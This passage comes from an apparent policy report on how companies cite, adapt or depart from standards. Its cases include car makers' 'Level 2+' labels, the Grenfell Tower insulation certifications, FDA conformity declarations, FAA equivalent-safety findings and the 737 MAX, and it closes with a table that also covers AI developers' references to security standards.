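There is decent evidence that a driving system's name affects what people think they can safely do while using it. In 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver considered two of five names for Level 2 systems, without being told the manufacturers, and judged which behaviours would be safe while the system was on. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands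 off the wheel, while no other name exceeded 33 per cent. About 6 per cent thought they could safely nap with "Autopilot" on, against 3 per cent for the other names.

Roughly 800 drivers judged each name, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. "Autopilot" made people more willing to take their hands off the wheel than any other name, including "Super Cruise", the name of a General Motors system designed for hands-free driving. Yet Tesla told Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel. Some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so the result may partly reflect its reputation. The survey also measured opinions, and people may drive more carefully than their answers suggest.

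In the same year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, ran an experiment with 90 people. One group was briefed on a system called "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its abilities. The other was briefed on the same system under the name "DriveAssist", with more emphasis on its limits. Both briefings were accurate, but the first group expected more of the system. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name contributed.

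Neither study tested "Level 2+". Their results make it plausible that some buyers read too much into the plus, but a plus sign is a much weaker hint than the word "Autopilot", so its effect could be small.

### China's official classes within Level 2

China's regulators first tried to restrict how carmakers described their driving systems. On 29 March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province. On 16 April, the industry ministry told carmakers to state the limits of their systems clearly and not to exaggerate or advertise falsely. By early May, the cars were the same, but some showrooms of Xiaomi, Li Auto, NIO, Avatr and XPeng had replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving", according to 虎嗅网.

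The change was incomplete. 虎嗅网 found that one supplier's website in 2026 still displayed "smart driving" prominently at the top of the page, with the driver's duties at the bottom. It observes that such marketing can mislead even if every sentence is legally defensible. In December 2026, *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶*, a column in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), complained that some carmakers still advertised "hands-off driving" and journeys with "zero takeovers".

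The column also gives an example of the driver's duty at Level 2. In March 2025, a man whose car had a burst tyre walked about 50 metres back along the road to set out a warning triangle. A car with its navigation assistance engaged hit and killed him. According to the judgment, the Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road. The court gave the driver of the car that hit him a suspended sentence of 11 months.

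China has since dealt with the problem that the plus was meant to solve. In mid-2026 it published GB 47955-2026, a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems that takes effect on 1 January 2027. By 王's account, it divides them into three classes:

- Basic single-lane systems control speed and keep the car in its lane, and may not change lanes.
- Basic multi-lane systems can also change lanes, but only when the driver operates the indicator.
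- Navigation assistance follows a route and can decide for itself when to overtake or take a slip road.

The standard also sets testable requirements. At 80 km/h, a car must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and slow down in time. The system must alert drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road for five seconds. Models already in production have until January 2028 to comply. 王 expects the classes to end labels such as "L2.5", "L2.9" and "L2++", though carmakers' response to the 2025 instructions gives some reason to doubt this.

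These three classes divide Level 2 without conflicting with J3016. They have names instead of numbers between 2 and 3, and the driver has to watch the road in all of them. The names let a buyer tell a lane-keeping system from one that follows a route, without implying that the driver has less to watch for in either.

"Level 2+" does not mark a step toward Level 3, because SAE's numbers don't rank capability. A more capable car is no closer to Level 3 while its driver must keep watching. An added grade makes more sense on a scale like RAND's, which ranks the strength of attackers, and in that respect Google's "Security Level 2+" is easier to defend. But whoever adds a grade also has to define it precisely enough for others to test. Otherwise a competitor can use the same label for something else, as NVIDIA did with "Level 2+" a year after Mobileye.

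## Grenfell Tower: fire standards cited for products that had not met them

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread quickly mainly because contractors had recently clad the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Foam insulation behind the panels also contributed. Britain had several fire tests for products like these, whereas SAE's driving levels come with no tests. The manufacturers cited the fire tests in their marketing. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower public inquiry's final report, found that they had done this dishonestly and that the bodies meant to check their claims had failed to do so.

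### How a tall wall could comply

The law in England required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and official guidance called Approved Document B suggested how to meet that requirement. For buildings over 18 metres tall, or about six storeys, the guidance offered two main routes. Designers could choose each material separately, with a Class 0 outer surface and insulation of "limited combustibility", or they could use combustible insulation if the complete wall had passed a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. Many designers also relied on desktop studies, in which someone predicted from earlier tests that an untested wall would pass.

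| Term | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | How a product's surface reacts to flame in two small tests, BS 476 Parts 6 and 7 | Whether the material underneath burns |
| Limited combustibility | A material that burns very little, within limits defined in the guidance | How the rest of the wall behaves |
| BS 8414 | How one complete wall behaves in a large fire, judged against criteria in a document called BR 135 | How the same insulation behaves in any other wall |

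BS 8414 has one part for walls with a masonry backing and another for walls on a steel frame, so a pass under one part doesn't count under the other.

### K15 and the 2005 test

Kingspan's K15 is a rigid phenolic foam board with foil on both faces. It made up only about 5 per cent of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, and Kingspan did not know it was there until after the fire. The Inquiry examined it closely because Kingspan's marketing had encouraged a competitor to market its own product the same way.

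No phenolic foam can be a material of limited combustibility, and almost every Kingspan witness admitted knowing this. The guidance therefore allowed K15, Kingspan's phenolic foam, on a tall building only as part of a wall that had passed BS 8414.

In May 2005, the testing laboratory BRE burned a wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation, and the wall appeared to meet the criteria. It had a masonry backing and an outer layer of non-combustible, cement-based board that nobody would use as cladding. Kingspan had chosen the board to represent non-combustible cladding in general and hoped that BRE would write a report extending the result to other walls, but BRE refused. Ivor Meredith, who had arranged the test for Kingspan, later told his managers that BRE was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

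Kingspan advertised a general approval anyway. In a January 2006 flyer, it claimed that K15 had been "awarded certification to BS 8414-1", although the test does not produce a certificate or rate individual components. After BRE complained, Kingspan dropped the words "certified" and "approved" but still claimed that K15 was acceptable above 18 metres.

### A new foam under the old name

By September 2006, Kingspan was selling a different K15. It had changed the chemicals that make the foam expand and added small holes to the foil. The foil's manufacturer had warned that the holes could let gases from the heated foam escape and burn. Kingspan did not tell customers about these changes and went on citing the 2005 test.

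| Test | K15 used | Wall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old foam | Cement-based board on masonry | Appeared to meet the criteria |
| December 2007 to June 2008, four tests | New foam, as sold | Aluminium panels or rendered boards on steel frames | All failed |
| January 2014 | Unclear | Laminate boards | Failed |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Laminate boards | Failed |
| July 2014 | Another trial version | Terracotta tiles | Met the criteria |

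Meredith called the December 2007 test a "raging inferno". BRE stopped it early for fear of setting the laboratory on fire. Kingspan's managers pointed out that a failed system test doesn't prove that the insulation was at fault. But Meredith reported that the new foam had burned "on its own steam", and in small tests in 2008 it gave off twice as much heat as the old foam. Kingspan kept selling the new foam while looking for a version that would pass.

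When a wall finally passed in July 2014, Kingspan used the result to sell standard K15, although the foam in the test was a trial version that it never sold. It did not withdraw the relevant reports until October 2020. The failed test from March 2014 also helped Kingspan. BRE's report did not make the failure clear, and consultants and others used it to support 29 desktop studies, according to Construction Management's *Grenfell*.

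### What the certificates said

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, issued a certificate for Kingspan's K15 insulation in October 2008. The first draft of the certificate had described K15 as combustible and limited its use to buildings with no storey above 18 metres. Kingspan persuaded the BBA to remove the limit and supplied much of the text that replaced it.

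In the final certificate, the BBA wrote that K15 "meets the criteria" in BR 135, which apply only to whole walls. It rated the product Class 0 without any evidence for the foam then on sale. It also changed the description of the backing of the wall tested in 2005 from "blockwork" to "non combustible". A Kingspan manager, Philip Heath, had suggested this change because it "might allow us a little spin in the future". The BBA directed anyone planning a building above 18 metres to seek advice from the certificate holder, Kingspan.

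Two months later, the BBA proposed adding to the certificate that the test covered one specific construction on masonry. Heath told his colleagues, "Let the file gather dust, guys". The amended certificate probably did not appear until July 2013.

Kingspan got an even more useful certificate in May 2009 from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building plans. The certificate stated that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility" and was therefore suitable for use above 18 metres. David Jones, the council officer who wrote it, worked in Herefordshire, which had no buildings that tall. He had no training in fire testing, and LABC had assured him that he could rely on the BBA's certificate. He thought "limited combustibility" meant that a material was hard to ignite. Kingspan saw his draft and did not correct it.

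The BBA had copied part of its certificate's text from Kingspan, and LABC had relied on the BBA, so the two certificates only looked like independent confirmation of Kingspan's claims. Kingspan then cancelled its large fire tests. By August 2009, Meredith noted that customers had stopped asking whether they could use K15 on tall buildings.

### What a designer would have concluded

Suppose an architect in 2010 wanted to use K15 behind aluminium panels on a 12-storey steel-framed building. She would read in the BBA's certificate that K15 had met the criteria on a non-combustible backing, and might reasonably think this covered a steel frame with a non-combustible board over it. If she contacted Kingspan, as the BBA advised, it would almost certainly tell her that K15 was suitable. LABC's certificate would seem to confirm this, because it treated K15 as insulation of limited combustibility,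 which needed no system test.

The evidence behind all this was one test on a wall with a different backing, different cladding and a foam that Kingspan no longer made. Two of the failed tests, in December 2007 and April 2008, were much closer to her design, with steel frames, aluminium panels and the new foam. The certificates did not mention these tests because Kingspan had not told the BBA or LABC about them.

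A specialist could have noticed the problem. Wintech, a façade consultancy, had questioned since 2006 whether the 2005 test applied to steel-framed buildings. In 2014 the building inspection company NHBC called LABC's wording on limited combustibility "all garbage". But NHBC had accepted Kingspan's advice on tall buildings until late 2013, so it seems unfair to blame an ordinary architect for trusting that advice.

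### The products that covered the tower

Arconic made the aluminium panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. A fabricator could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into trays, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. In December 2004, a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel achieved European class B, which the English guidance accepted for the outer surface of a tall building. The laboratory stopped the test on the cassette after 850 seconds because it was giving off too much heat, so the cassette received no class.

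Even the better result was doubtful. Claude Wehrle, a technical manager at Arconic, wrote in 2016 that the company had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass. Arconic nevertheless told customers that the panel was class B in either form. It gave the BBA the riveted result and withheld the cassette result, and the BBA certified the panel in January 2008 without distinguishing the two forms. In 2014 Arconic sent that certificate to Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor, which installed the panels as cassettes.

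Most of the tower's insulation came from Celotex, which had been trying to work out how Kingspan could sell combustible foam for tall buildings. In 2014, Celotex passed a BS 8414 test by secretly placing fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall. It then marketed its foam as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height", but disclosed in the small print that the test applied only to a complete system.

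### The certifiers and the guidance

The Inquiry found "serious incompetence" at the BBA and LABC. Both negotiated the wording of their certificates with the manufacturer, and neither insisted on test results that supported it. In Arconic's case, the BBA already had the French laboratory's report, which limited class B to the riveted panel, so it could have found the problem. In August 2017, seven weeks after the fire, the BBA reissued the certificate with the class B rating still in it.

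LABC also had commercial reasons to keep manufacturers happy. In 2009, a director of Rockwool, a Kingspan competitor, complained that K15 was not of limited combustibility. LABC's technical director dismissed the complaint as a rival's grievance. In 2014, LABC kept extending K15's certificate despite the missing test evidence, while preparing a quote to certify up to 30 more Kingspan products.

The government's guidance would have been a problem even if every company had been honest. In 1997, a similar Arconic panel, also with a 3-millimetre polyethylene core, performed well enough in laboratory testing to meet Class 0. A thin aluminium skin can protect the core in a small test but not in a large fire. The Independent reported that the Inquiry found the guidance "fundamentally defective" and Class 0 "wholly inappropriate" for the outside of tall buildings. The same article wrongly explained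 Class 0 as "meaning 'limited combustibility'", a confusion that had helped to sell K15.

In July 2014, a civil servant at the housing ministry sent NHBC what he called a "friendly warning" about using K15 on tall buildings. More generally, the Inquiry found that governments had "ignored, delayed or disregarded" concerns about safety, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*.

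### The companies' replies

On the day the report came out, Kingspan acknowledged "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its British insulation business, according to Shares Magazine's *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell Inquiry report*. On its website about the inquiry, Kingspan admits that it should have disclosed the use of trial foam in 2014. It also describes early versions of the certificates, which it had partly written, as "capable of being misunderstood".

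Kingspan (2020) also argued that later tests had "supported and validated" its earlier claims. In its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 closing statements* (2021), Kingspan counted 14 successful tests and expressed confidence in K15 as part of "appropriate cladding systems". These tests are good evidence that some walls containing K15 can pass. But Kingspan did not have the results when it made its claims in 2006, and they can't show that K15 suits tall buildings in general.

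Kingspan denies that its failings contributed to the fire and says that the type of insulation made no material difference. The second claim could be true even though the foam contributed, because another combustible foam might have burned in much the same way. The Inquiry made a more indirect case against Kingspan, finding that it had created the conditions in which Celotex's dishonesty could flourish, but it held Celotex responsible for its own choices.

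Wehrle said on Arconic's behalf that colleagues had regarded the failed cassette test as a rogue result. He argued that the test involved only one sample and that the BBA should have asked for anything else it needed. The Inquiry rejected this. Arconic's contract required it to disclose its test data, and the company could have repeated the test if it had really thought the result was a fluke.

### Dishonesty and ambiguity

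Clearer definitions in the standards would not have prevented the worst claims about these products. Kingspan's staff understood that BS 8414 applied only to the wall tested, and they hid the new foam, the failed tests and the trial version. Arconic hid the cassette result. A certifier who demanded every test report might have prevented these claims.

Kingspan's claim to Class 0 is a less clear case. The guidance allowed a composite product to qualify if its "surface" passed, so Kingspan attached the foil alone to a board that couldn't burn and tested that. The Inquiry called this reading over-literal and artificial, and one Kingspan employee called it "a bit of a cheat". The wording gave Kingspan an argument for its claim, but the company knew that the complete new board kept failing to reach Class 0 and didn't tell customers.

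Jones made an honest mistake. "Limited combustibility" has a technical definition but sounds like ordinary English, and a foam that chars and is hard to light seems to fit the ordinary meaning. LABC's reviewers missed the error too. Smith reports in *A disaster waiting to happen* that the Inquiry's chairman thought incompetence explained most of the organisations' failings, and "dishonesty and greed" only some.

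Grenfell is therefore weak evidence about the honesty of a company that discloses its departure from a standard. Google states in a footnote that it uses RAND's goals without RAND's measures, and nobody has shown that it is hiding failed tests. An AI developer's reference to RAND SL3 also differs from a product certificate, which architects use to choose materials.

K15's certificate is more relevant to such cases, because the BBA eventually disclosed the limit. In December 2013 it stated in a footnote that the 2005 test covered one specific construction and that any other combination needed its own test. Kingspan's staff were pleased that the restrictions were in "the smallest possible font and buried deep in the certificate itself". LABC learned in 2014 that the BBA's certificate had become more restrictive, but it did not correct its own certificate or warn the councils that had relied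 on it. An accurate footnote can protect careful readers of that document, but not people who rely on an older version or someone else's summary.

### Reform and prosecutions

In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats above 18 metres, which removed the BS 8414 route for those buildings. Inside Housing reported that Kingspan had hired lobbyists to help keep that route open. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025.

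Reform of product testing and certification has been slower. The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answering to one minister, according to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*. The housing ministry (MHCLG) published its plans for products in the *Construction Products Reform White Paper* in February 2026. The plans include licences for the bodies that test and certify products, and clearer safety information on labels, according to the law firm Beale & Co.

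Licensing addresses one of the main failures with K15, but it won't be enough. The national accreditation service had already accredited the BBA, and LABC treated this as a reason not to check the BBA's work. A regulator would also have to look at the test reports behind at least some certificates.

The ministry also plans a general safety requirement for products that no designated standard covers. Mills & Reeve's *Construction products regulatory reforms* reports that breaches could lead to unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. In its *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement*, MHCLG aimed to introduce the regulations by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027, more than ten years after the fire.

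In September 2026, the police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry and the local council. The possible offences also include fraud. Prosecutors have promised to decide before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be hard to build, partly because the chains of responsibility are complex.

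## Medical devices and aircraft: departing from a standard in the open

Kingspan kept citing a fire test after changing the foam, without telling its customers or certifiers. American regulators of medical devices and aircraft let companies depart from a standard or rule if they tell the regulator what they have changed and provide evidence that the product is still safe.

### The FDA's list of recognised standards

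The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence on many medical devices before companies may sell them. A company can save itself and the agency work by citing consensus standards, which bodies such as ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop with manufacturers and other experts. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains how.

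The FDA keeps a public database of the standards it recognises, meaning those it considers suitable for companies to declare conformity with. Each recognition number refers to one edition. When a new edition replaces an old one, the database gives the date after which the FDA will stop accepting declarations of conformity with the old one. The FDA can recognise a new edition soon after publication, as it did in late December 2019 with that year's edition of ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*).

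The FDA can also recognise only part of a standard, and when it does, it tells manufacturers which part it leaves out. ISO 10993-1 covers the biological safety of devices that touch the body. In May 2026 the FDA recognised its latest edition without Clause 6.9, on estimating biological risk, and without the words "consumer products or" in another clause, according to Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard*.

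Companies don't have to use any of these standards unless a regulation incorporates one. Even full conformity usually provides only part of the evidence the FDA needs, because a device may raise questions that no standard addresses.

### Two ways to cite a standard

A company can submit a declaration of conformity to a recognised standard only if it has finished the testing and met every requirement, with no departures. A promise to conform before the product goes on sale doesn't qualify. According to the National Law Review, the draft guidance made an exception for "inapplicable requirements", but the final version omits that exception. The omission probably matters little, since a requirement for battery-powered devices doesn't apply to a device that plugs into the wall.

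FDA lists eight things that a declaration should contain:

- the name and address of the company responsible
- the product's name, model number and other identifying details
- a statement that it conforms
- the standards, with any options the company chose within them
- the recognition number of each standard
- the date and place of issue
- the signature, name and position of the person responsible
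- any limits on the declaration, such as what the company tested or how long the declaration is valid

The FDA also recommends that a company test the finished product it will sell, and asks it to justify any differences between the tested product and the one sold that could affect performance. Under this guidance, Kingspan would have needed to justify testing its trial foam.

"General use" covers every other way of relying on a standard. The company may have followed only part of the standard, changed a test method, or chosen a standard that the FDA doesn't recognise. The FDA then recommends that the company explain its basis for using the standard this way and provide the supporting data.

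This is a recommendation because FDA guidance isn't legally binding. But a company that ignores it can expect questions, since the FDA still has to decide whether the evidence is enough. The law is stricter about declarations of conformity. Falsifying one is a prohibited act, and a device that doesn't fully conform to the standard its maker declared is legally "adulterated", which makes it unlawful to sell.

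A declaration doesn't always replace the data. What else the FDA wants to see depends on how much the standard itself settles:

| Does the standard include a test method? | Does it include a pass mark? | What the FDA expects with the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing more |
| Yes | No | The pass mark the company used and a summary of its results |
| No | Yes | Supporting documentation |
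| No | No | The complete test report |

The less a standard specifies, the more evidence a company has to give the FDA, because the FDA can learn less from a bare claim to meet the standard.

### An infusion pump and a radio test

Suppose a company makes a home infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The standard IEC 60601-1-2 covers whether such equipment keeps working near phones, radios and other electrical devices. Its 2014 edition requires a home device to withstand radio waves with a field strength of 10 volts per metre at frequencies from 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz.

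The standard specifies the radio waves, but the company defines what counts as a pass. The company might decide that the pump must stay within 5 per cent of the set dose. A careless competitor could allow 30 per cent and pass the same test with a dangerous pump. FDA cites this standard as an example of one that does not set specific pass marks for every necessary test, so both companies should submit their criteria and results with their declarations.

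Suppose the first company's laboratory can't test above 1 GHz. The company can't sign a declaration, and the gap matters because Wi-Fi and many mobile phone signals use higher frequencies. It can still cite the standard under general use. It would state which frequencies it left out and why, and offer other evidence, such as tests with phones and routers beside the pump. FDA reviewers might reject this and insist on the full test, but they would know about the gap. If the company had written only that the pump was "aligned with IEC 60601-1-2", the reviewers would have had to find the gap themselves.

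ISO 14971 leaves even more to the manufacturer. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risks and control them, but lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk, as ISO 42001 does for an organisation. The FDA considers standards like this too general for a declaration alone to show conformity, and recommends adding a summary report with test results.

### Mistaken and false declarations

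The FDA acknowledges that companies "do not always use consensus standards appropriately". Some cite an edition the FDA doesn't recognise, some overlook that it has recognised only part of a standard, and others cite a standard that doesn't apply to their type of device. The FDA's guidance gives no figures on how common these errors are. They seem more like carelessness than deceit, and reviewers can catch many of them by checking the FDA's database of recognised standards.

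Fabricated test results are harder to catch. In February 2024 the FDA warned manufacturers that it was seeing more unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, including results that were invented or copied from other submissions. A company could sign a declaration based on such results in good faith, and nothing in the declaration would reveal the problem. The company must keep the underlying data, and the FDA may ask for it at any time, but the agency generally doesn't ask when the standard includes its own test method and pass mark.

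The FDA often looks more closely at a company that says it followed only part of a standard than at one that says it followed all of it. This is sensible if both are honest, because the company that followed only part has more to explain. But it gives a dishonest company a reason to claim that it meets the whole standard. Penalties for false declarations are meant to offset this, but they only deter companies that think someone might look at the data.

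### Equivalent safety for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs against legally binding rules. Some of these rules are very specific, down to the position of a lever. If a design doesn't literally meet a rule, the FAA can still approve it by making an "equivalent level of safety finding", which means that other features compensate for the departure. When a feature is so novel that the existing rules don't adequately cover it, the FAA writes new requirements, called special conditions.

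Makers of individual parts and equipment can also ask to depart from an FAA performance standard. Under the FAA's *Approval for deviation*, they must show that other design features provide equivalent safety and send the agency the relevant data.

For a whole aircraft, the manufacturer has to request the finding and supply the evidence. The FAA office handling the project records both sides' positions in an "issue paper" and drafts a memorandum. FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) requires the memorandum to include:

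- the background, including why the design needs a finding
- the rule concerned
- the features that don't comply
- the features that compensate for them
- an explanation of how these provide the safety that the rule intended
- the project office's recommendation

A separate part of the FAA, responsible for the rules on that type of aircraft, must approve the memorandum before the FAA certifies the design. The FAA then publishes it and lists its number on the aircraft's type certificate data sheet, a public summary of the rules the design had to meet. The manufacturer's trade secrets stay in the issue paper and project files.

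### The Boeing 787's flap lever

Boeing needed a finding for the lever that controls the 787's flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed. The rule, § 25.777(e), requires this lever to be "on top of the pedestal, aft of the throttles" (the engine power levers). Boeing put it to the right of the throttles, on the same axis, instead of behind them.

In FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006), the agency first worked out what the rule was for. It had no written guidance on the point, but concluded that the rule was meant to stop pilots from moving the wrong lever. The memorandum lists four compensating features:

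- Seven earlier Boeing models, from the 707 to the 777, had the same or a similar layout. They had flown more than 480 million hours without any reported problem with the levers' positions.
- The flap lever was further to the side of the throttles than the rule required.
- A pilot had to lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, while the throttles only turned.
- The airspeed display showed extra markings that changed with the position of the flaps, so a pilot was more likely to notice a mistake.

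The FAA agreed that the sideways gap and the different movements adequately protected against confusion. It added that the service record supported this and that pilots of other Boeing aircraft already knew the layout. It did not repeat the argument about the airspeed display, which the memorandum describes as "Boeing's position". A reader can tell which arguments the FAA relied on and which it only recorded. Stephen Boyd, the manager of the FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate, signed the memorandum.

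The service record is the strongest evidence here. Pilots may not report every time they reach for the wrong lever and correct themselves, so "no issues have been reported" doesn't mean that it never happened. But a layout that often caused serious confusion would probably have come to light in 260 million flights. The FAA could also compare the design with the rule's clear purpose, which would have been much harder if the rule had existed for several reasons that nobody had written down.

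### Escape slides and the use of precedent

The 787's escape slides show how a substitute can be stricter than the original rule in one respect and looser in another. For the main type of exit on the 787, the rules allowed ten seconds to open the door and another six for the slide to inflate. Boeing asked to exceed the six seconds. The FAA agreed in its *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005), provided the door and slide together were ready within ten seconds.

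| Door opens in | Slide inflates in | Total | Meets the original rules? | Meets the finding's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | No | Yes |
| 9 seconds | 5 seconds | 14 seconds | Yes | No |

For passengers in a burning aircraft, the total time matters more than how it is split between the door and the slide, so the substitute looks at least as good as the rule. Anyone can check this reasoning because both the rule and the substitute include numbers.

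Boeing had already obtained similar findings for new versions of the 767 and 777 because it thought their existing slides might take longer than six seconds. It then asked for one for the 787 because that aircraft's slides would be similar to the 777's. Reusing old slides on a new version of an old aircraft is understandable, but the 787 was a new design. If a regulator keeps accepting the same departure from a rule, its most frequent applicant could avoid ever having to meet that rule.

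Sometimes it is better to change the rule. FAA's *Transport Airplane Issues List and Release Notes* (2025) says manufacturers may need an equivalent safety finding to use certain failure criteria when they assess flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. But this applies only to aircraft certified under rules that predate a particular amendment, which suggests that the later rules accept those criteria.

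### A consultation on aircraft doors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks the public to comment on important findings before it decides. EASA's *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.783* for the Boeing 777-9 concerned two small access doors. The rule requires protection against a door opening in flight after any single structural failure, but each of these doors had only one latch pin. If the pin failed while the cabin was unpressurised, the door could open.

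In its proposal, Boeing noted that the doors opened inwards, that only maintenance staff would use them, and that the pins were far stronger than normal flight required. It also argued that an unlatched door would not endanger the aircraft. One of its nine reasons was that no single structural failure could let either door open, which seems to contradict the need for a finding, but Boeing clarified in the next reason that this excluded the latch pin. A member of the public could raise such a point during the consultation, which had to last at least three weeks, whereas the FAA publishes its memoranda after it has decided.

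### The four elements of a declared departure

The FDA and aviation regulators ask for much the same information when a company departs from a standard or rule. To declare a departure properly, the company identifies the clause, gives its reason, and describes what it will do instead. A named party outside the company judges the departure.

| Element | Infusion pump (invented example) | Boeing 787 flap lever | Boeing 777-9 access doors |
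|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Radio test in IEC 60601-1-2, above 1 GHz | § 25.777(e), lever behind the throttles | CS 25.783(a)(1), no opening after a single failure |
| Reason | Laboratory can't test at those frequencies | Implied: same layout as Boeing's other aircraft | Design has a single latch pin; no reason given for choosing it |
| Substitute | Tests with phones and routers | Sideways gap, different movements, service record | Inward opening, stronger pin, trained users |
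| Judge | FDA | FAA | EASA, after public consultation |

Companies explain their reason for departing from a standard less than any other element. FAA memoranda must explain why a design needs a finding, but the one on the flap lever mostly establishes that the lever breaks the rule, not why Boeing wanted it there. This doesn't make the lever less safe, but a good explanation helps a regulator distinguish a departure that solves a real problem from one that only saves money, which is useful when the next company asks for the same thing.

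A substitute for a standard is of little use unless someone judges whether it is good enough, as the trouble over "equivalent" cloud services for defence contractors showed. Even then, the information doesn't always reach the public. Anyone can read the FAA's memorandum on the flap lever, but most of the test data that device companies send the FDA stays confidential, so patients and doctors have to trust that the FDA's reviewers asked the right questions.

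### Who judged the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The crashes show how a new feature or a departure from a standard can go without proper examination. Boeing had no equivalent safety finding for MCAS, so the crashes aren't evidence that the FAA judged one badly.

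The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) found that some FAA staff knew of the MCAS software, but that the information was scattered among documents and groups. Boeing hadn't updated some of its certification documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The reviewers believed that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

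The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and later delegated more. It also handed over safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

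Delegation can work, and the reviewers did not oppose it in principle. The FAA itself must still approve an equivalent safety finding. But the FAA can judge a departure only if someone reports it, and the agency had so few engineers of its own that it depended heavily on Boeing to do so.

The reviewers also found partial adoption that nobody had properly declared. The FAA and Boeing had applied only part of § 25.1302, which requires cockpit systems that trained crews can use safely, and nobody had assessed MCAS against it. But the MAX's data sheet listed exceptions for about 40 rules and none for this one, so a reader would conclude that the whole aircraft met it. Boeing had also used parts of several FAA guidance documents to show that its systems were safe. The reviewers found no formal record of which parts, and thought the FAA should have put the arrangement in writing.

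These omissions were harder to notice because the data sheet listed so many other exceptions. A reader who sees 40 exceptions will reasonably assume that the list is complete. A document that lists none, such as an AI developer's claim to be "aligned with" a standard, might at least make a careful reader suspicious.

An outside judge can also give in to the company. A House committee's investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). One such dispute was about whether the MAX's rudder cables were protected enough from fragments of a broken engine. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the international reviewers had separately concluded that the FAA was not involved enough in assessing MCAS.

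In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. Under that law, Boeing would have had to describe MCAS to the FAA even if it saw no departure from any rule. The FAA issued new rules for delegation in October 2025 in *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). The FAA (2024) had written that its draft of these rules would incorporate policies adopted to carry out parts of the 2020 law.

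## Dilution, misleading readers or useful flexibility: comparing the cases

The eight cases differ most in how visible the departure from the standard is and in who can object to it.

| Case | Standard cited | Part kept | Where the departure appears | Who checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | RAND security levels | Goals, not measures | Footnote, with "goals/principles" in the main text | Google | At least one careful review repeated the level without the exclusion |
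| Anthropic | RAND SL4, as advice to the industry | Unclear | The word "roughly" | Anthropic, plus an outside reviewer in some cases | Its first Risk Report did not assess its security against SL4 |
| OpenAI | NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 | Unclear ("informed by") | Nowhere | Nobody named | Outsiders have nothing to test |
| SB 53 and the EU Code | Unnamed standards; RAND SL3 in a draft of the Code | SB 53: a duty to describe an approach. Code: its own measures, no RAND level | The final Code omits RAND | California's attorney general; the European Commission | Developers choose their own wording and security goals |
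| Defence contractors | NIST SP 800-171 | At MORSECORP, about a fifth of the requirements | Nowhere; the reported score hid it | Mostly the contractor | Settlements under the False Claims Act |
| Carmakers | SAE driving levels | The number 2, with a plus added | The label itself | Nobody | One label with several meanings |
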